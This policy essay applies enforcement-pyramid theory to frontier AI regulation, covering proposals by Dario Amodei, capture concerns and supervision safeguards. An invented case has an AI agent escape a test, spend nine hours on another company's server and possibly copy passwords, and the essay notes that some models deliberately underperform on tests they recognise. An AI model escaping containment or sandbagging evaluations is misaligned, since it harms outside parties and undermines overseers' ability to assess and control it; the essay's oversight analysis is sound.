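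The most recent plan comes from a developer, Anthropic, whose chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), set out principles for legislation on November 30, 2026, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, counts five: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators inside each company with employee-like access, a "speed limit" on using AI to improve AI, and slower progress at the frontier. AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026) adds that a developer would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one, and that Amodei suggested letting the government block training or releases. In June, Anthropic had also proposed fines based on worldwide revenue, rising with repeated violations, according to Quartz (2026). Together, these plans contain most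 of the levels of an enforcement pyramid.

David Sacks, a White House adviser, called the November plan "regulatory capture". The charge usually means that a leading company wants rules that would hold back its rivals. There are some grounds for suspicion. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, pointed out in September that Anthropic was winning the AI race and preparing to sell shares, and asked whether the industry should be allowed to police itself. But a compulsory wait would probably hurt the company with the strongest model most, because it has the most to gain from using that model. The rules would more clearly favour large companies if they also covered small ones that could not afford to comply, but a high spending threshold would exempt those small companies.

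Saunders (2026), in *AIPolitics 29*, reports that Sacks answered Amodei's earlier call for a slowdown by telling the leading companies to go ahead with one and stop pretending they needed anyone's permission. That advice has limits, because a company that slows down alone risks losing its lead. Anthropic itself has adopted a voluntary wait of only 14 days, according to Parekh (2026) in *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’*. Amodei wants the law to impose a far longer wait on every company.

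The plan's origin is weak evidence of whether it would lead to capture, meaning a regulator that serves the firms. That would depend more on who chose the evaluators inside each company, who paid them and who decided what they could publish.

### A missing incident

An invented case shows how the levels of a pyramid might work together. A developer's AI agent escapes from a test and spends nine hours on another company's server. The developer has to report serious incidents to the agency every three months, but it leaves this one out of its report. The other company finds traces of the agent in its logs and tells the agency.

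| Step | What the agency does | Time before the next step |
|---|---|---|
| Written question | Asks whether any agent reached an outside system that quarter | 5 days |
| On-site examination | Reads logs and messages, and interviews staff | 10 days |
| Public finding | Publishes what happened and what the report left out | 5 days |
| Corrective order | Orders the developer to correct the report and secure its tests | 14 days |
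| Fine | Fines the developer for the omission and for ignoring the order | 14 days |
| Limits on internal use | Bars the developer from using the agent in its own research | 14 days |
| Suspended release | Bars the developer from releasing new models | Until it complies |

A developer that resisted at every step would reach the top of the pyramid after 62 days, but most cases should end much sooner. Suppose the developer answers the written question within two days, hands over complete logs and explains that an engineer had recorded the escape as a failed test. The agency compares the logs with the other company's, asks the developer to change how it classifies incidents, and closes the case with a private letter.

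Suppose instead that the developer denies everything, and supervisors then find messages in which a manager removed the incident from a draft. The agency publishes its finding. If the developer now admits what happened and corrects its report, the agency can reduce the fine in return for its candour and leave its research unrestricted. If the developer admits the truth only after the agency has limited its use of the agent, the limits should stay until an outside team has tested the repaired safeguards, because even an honest developer is dangerous if its test environment is insecure.

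The agency also has to be careful about how much it rewards a late confession. Suppose it fines a company nothing for reporting an incident unprompted, P if the company confesses when asked, and $100m if it lies. The developer thinks there is a 20 percent chance of getting the written question and a 60 percent chance that an examination would expose a lie. Whenever the incident comes out, bad press and delays cost the developer another $5m.

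- Once the question arrives, lying costs an average of 0.6 × $105m, or $63m. Confessing costs P + $5m, so the developer will confess if P is no more than $58m.
- Before any question arrives, reporting the incident costs $5m. Waiting, and confessing only if asked, costs an average of 0.2 × (P + $5m). The developer will report at once if P is at least $20m.

If P were only $10m, waiting would cost an average of $3m, and the developer would keep quiet until someone asked. If P were $80m, a developer that had not reported the incident before being asked, perhaps because its managers had only just learned of it, would lie. The agency won't know these figures, but it can make reporting early clearly cheaper than confessing when asked, and confessing clearly cheaper than lying.

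### When persuasion is too slow

Sixty-two days is far too long if the agent has copied passwords and could use them again. In *Regulatory Capitalism*, Braithwaite (2008) argues that regulators should normally start with dialogue, even when a nuclear plant operator flouts safety rules and puts thousands of lives at risk. He treats this as a presumption that can be overridden, since the police may have to shoot a man who has killed one hostage and threatens to kill another. Drawing on research about policing, he adds that a regulator should go straight to coercion when that would probably take less force overall than a series of failed steps.

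In the example, the agency could cut off the agent's network access on the first day and ask its questions afterwards. Suppose a week's pause costs the developer $50 million and would prevent a possible harm costing $10 billion. The pause is worthwhile if the chance of that harm is above 0.5 percent. Officials can't estimate such small chances reliably, so they will sometimes stop a harmless agent. The pause should therefore end after a week unless someone outside the supervisory team renews it, and it should not count against the developer's record.

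Escalation works only if somebody notices the danger in time. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026), which adapts bank regulation to AI, points out that a central bank can flood a failing financial system with money, but nobody has a similar remedy for a misaligned AI system that has spread. The law would have to require approval or a waiting period before any activity that could cause a catastrophe without warning. A pyramid can help enforce that requirement but can't replace it.

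### When the developer is too important to stop

The upper steps also depend on a government willing to use them. Ball and Ramakrishnan imagine an AI system that has hundreds of millions of users and handles billions of dollars of commerce a day. Withdrawing it would hurt those users immediately, and the developer would know that. The armed forces might depend on it too.

For this reason, the top two steps in the example leave existing products alone. Limits on internal use seem especially promising because they slow the developer's valuable research but let customers keep the models they already have, so few voters will notice. Mehta also suggests that the most important developers prepare plans for shutting down a model safely, as large banks prepare plans for their own failure. The plan would show officials which services depend on the model before they decide whether to stop it.

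None of this helps much if the government depends on the developer's research as well as its products. A government that sees AI as a race against China may be as unwilling to slow a leading developer's research as to close the company. The agency would then have to rely on fines and public findings, which the developer could decide to tolerate.

### When models change faster than cases

AI capabilities change over weeks or a few quarters, while credit cycles last years, so Mehta warns that AI supervisors would have much less time for judgement than bank supervisors do. During the 62 days in the example, the developer could replace the agent with a stronger one and argue that the case was out of date. The agency could prevent this by applying its orders to the company and any successor to the agent. This is another advantage of regulating companies instead of models.

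The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticises a proposed framework that would require CAISI to test models before release but not let it block them. If CAISI missed its deadline, the developer could release the model anyway, so an understaffed agency would have little effect. Barring release until the agency has finished would penalise honest developers for the agency's delays. A fairer rule would pause the countdown while the developer's answers are incomplete and resume it once the agency has everything it asked for.

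Some steps could also be automatic. Mehta proposes tightening controls as soon as a model crosses a danger threshold agreed in advance, without waiting for slower measures of risk. The developer would still need a quick way to challenge a faulty test.

### When nobody can tell who is cooperating

Robert Baldwin and Julia Black argued in *Really Responsive Regulation* (2008) that regulators should not base enforcement only on a firm's apparent attitude. Regulators should also consider how people inside the firm understand its situation, what other institutions are doing, how different enforcement tools work together, whether the rules are achieving their purpose, and how all of this is changing. An AI developer that answers a regulator promptly and politely might be honest or might have good lawyers, and one that answers slowly might be hiding something or might keep poor records.

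Braithwaite accepts part of this criticism. He thinks that when persuasion and penalties both fail, it may most often be because managers don't know how to comply. Researchers have shown that some AI models can deliberately do badly on tests they recognise, so even a capable and honest developer could mislead the agency by accident.

The agency can reduce this problem by basing each step on things it can check, such as whether the logs are complete, whether a repeated test gives the same result and whether the developer has made a promised repair. It can't always find out why something was missing, because a lie and a mistake may leave identical records. In doubtful cases it should order the correction and hold back the fine. Baldwin and Black's longer list of considerations would help an agency review its whole approach, but using all of it in every case would make decisions harder for developers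 to predict.

### Watching some developers more closely than others

Ayres and Braithwaite also suggested that in an industry with few firms, the state might regulate only some of them closely, which they called partial-industry intervention. In the 1980s, for example, American regulators controlled AT&T's long-distance telephone prices but regulated smaller rivals such as MCI much less. AT&T's regulated prices limited what the others could charge, and the less regulated firms showed what the industry could do with fewer rules. Firms under different rules also have less reason to lobby together.

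Regulating only some firms in an industry is better suited to controlling prices than catastrophic risks. A customer can leave a telephone company that charges too much, but the owner of a hacked server never chose the developer whose agent broke in. Leaving some frontier developers unregulated would also reward them for taking risks that their regulated rivals could not take.

A weaker version seems more useful. Every developer would have the same duties, but the agency would place its most intensive teams with two or three of them at a time. If those teams found three serious incidents for every one that the developers had reported, the agency would have reason to suspect that other developers were also underreporting. The agency could always include the developer with the most capable models and choose the others at random, which would protect it from accusations of favouritism. The developer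 under permanent supervision would probably complain that it was being penalised for its success, and the agency would have to keep the burden of supervision light enough that rivals did not avoid making visible progress to escape it.

### What safeguards against capture cost

Wills's article lists measures that could keep supervisors from becoming too close to the companies, but the agency loses some knowledge or trust with each one.

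| Safeguard | How it helps | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Rotating supervisors at least every five years | Newcomers question what their predecessors accepted | They have to learn the developer's systems and earn its staff's confidence |
| A cooling-off period of several years before a supervisor can join a developer | Supervisors have less reason to please a future employer | Some specialists will refuse to work for the agency |
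| Examining one issue across all developers | Unusual answers stand out | Supervisors learn less about each company, and developers worry about leaks to rivals |
| Overlapping agencies | A developer has to win over more than one | No agency can promise leniency on behalf of the others |
| Peer review by another organisation | Outsiders notice deference that a team has stopped seeing | More people see secrets, and the reviewers know the company less well |

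Cross-firm examinations look like the best use of resources for an agency overseeing nine developers. It could ask all nine in the same week how they decide which incidents to report, then send its permanent teams to check any answer that stood out. The teams would keep their knowledge of each company, and the agency could compare answers without revealing one developer's secrets to another.

Rotation can be gradual. A team of five could replace one member a year, so nobody would stay longer than five years and four of the five would always have some experience with the company.

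A long cooling-off period would be harder to justify. If a specialist could earn $500,000 a year more at a developer, a two-year ban would cost them $1m. The agency could pay part of that, or limit the ban to companies the specialist had supervised. In Australian nursing home regulation, inspectors' careers did little to explain how tough they were, so a strict ban might drive away good staff without preventing much regulatory capture.

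Overlapping agencies would need a shared rule on leniency, which the American states lack. Peer review is easier to add, as long as the agency removes the most sensitive technical details from the files.

These measures mostly address the risk of supervisors being too friendly with developers. Mehta also worries that a government could use supervision to spy on developers, force them to help its intelligence services or punish them for falling out of favour. The proposed remedies include legal limits on how officials may use what they learn, court review, and agency powers that expire unless legislators renew them. Developers would have more reason to be candid if they trusted those limits.

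### An international agency without sanctions

Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, thinks that Amodei relies too heavily on action within the United States. Lifland thinks making the risks very small would take many years of slower development, much longer than America's lead over China, so slowing down for that long would probably require an international agreement. An international agency could check whether developers were complying, but governments might well refuse to let it fine a company or stop a release.

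Braithwaite describes an idea, first developed by Peter Drahos, that a regulator too weak to apply more pressure itself can escalate by enlisting others that can. Britain's nursing home inspectorates had limited powers and few resources, but they put damning reports online, and banks became reluctant to lend to the homes. The Forest Stewardship Council, which sets standards for forestry, works with retailers that refuse to buy wood without its certificate.

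If a developer refused to explain a missing incident, an international AI agency could escalate like this:

1. It asks an independent evaluator to examine the available evidence.
2. It tells the developer's insurers and largest customers that it could not confirm the safety report.
3. It asks a stock market regulator to check whether the company misled its investors.
4. It passes the evidence to an authority with legal powers over the developer, such as the European Commission.

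Bank regulation offers a partial precedent. The Basel Committee sets international standards and national authorities implement them, so Mehta argues that AI could have common standards without a single global regulator. But a national authority may protect its country's leading developer. A regulator would also have little leverage over a company whose customers, investors and government all supported it, and even less over a secret state project.

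Moving back down the pyramid would also be harder than usual, because the agency would not control the partners it had enlisted. An insurer that had cancelled a policy might not restore it when the developer corrected its report. The agency would need to agree with its partners beforehand on what each would do and when each would stop.

Threatening a developer before those partners were ready would also be risky. The commander of a Portuguese riot police unit in Timor-Leste told Braithwaite in an interview that acting without solving the problem would provoke a reaction. He advised, "If you don't have sufficient capacity, don't act". An international agency following this advice would secure at least one partner with legal powers before telling a developer what would happen if it refused to answer.
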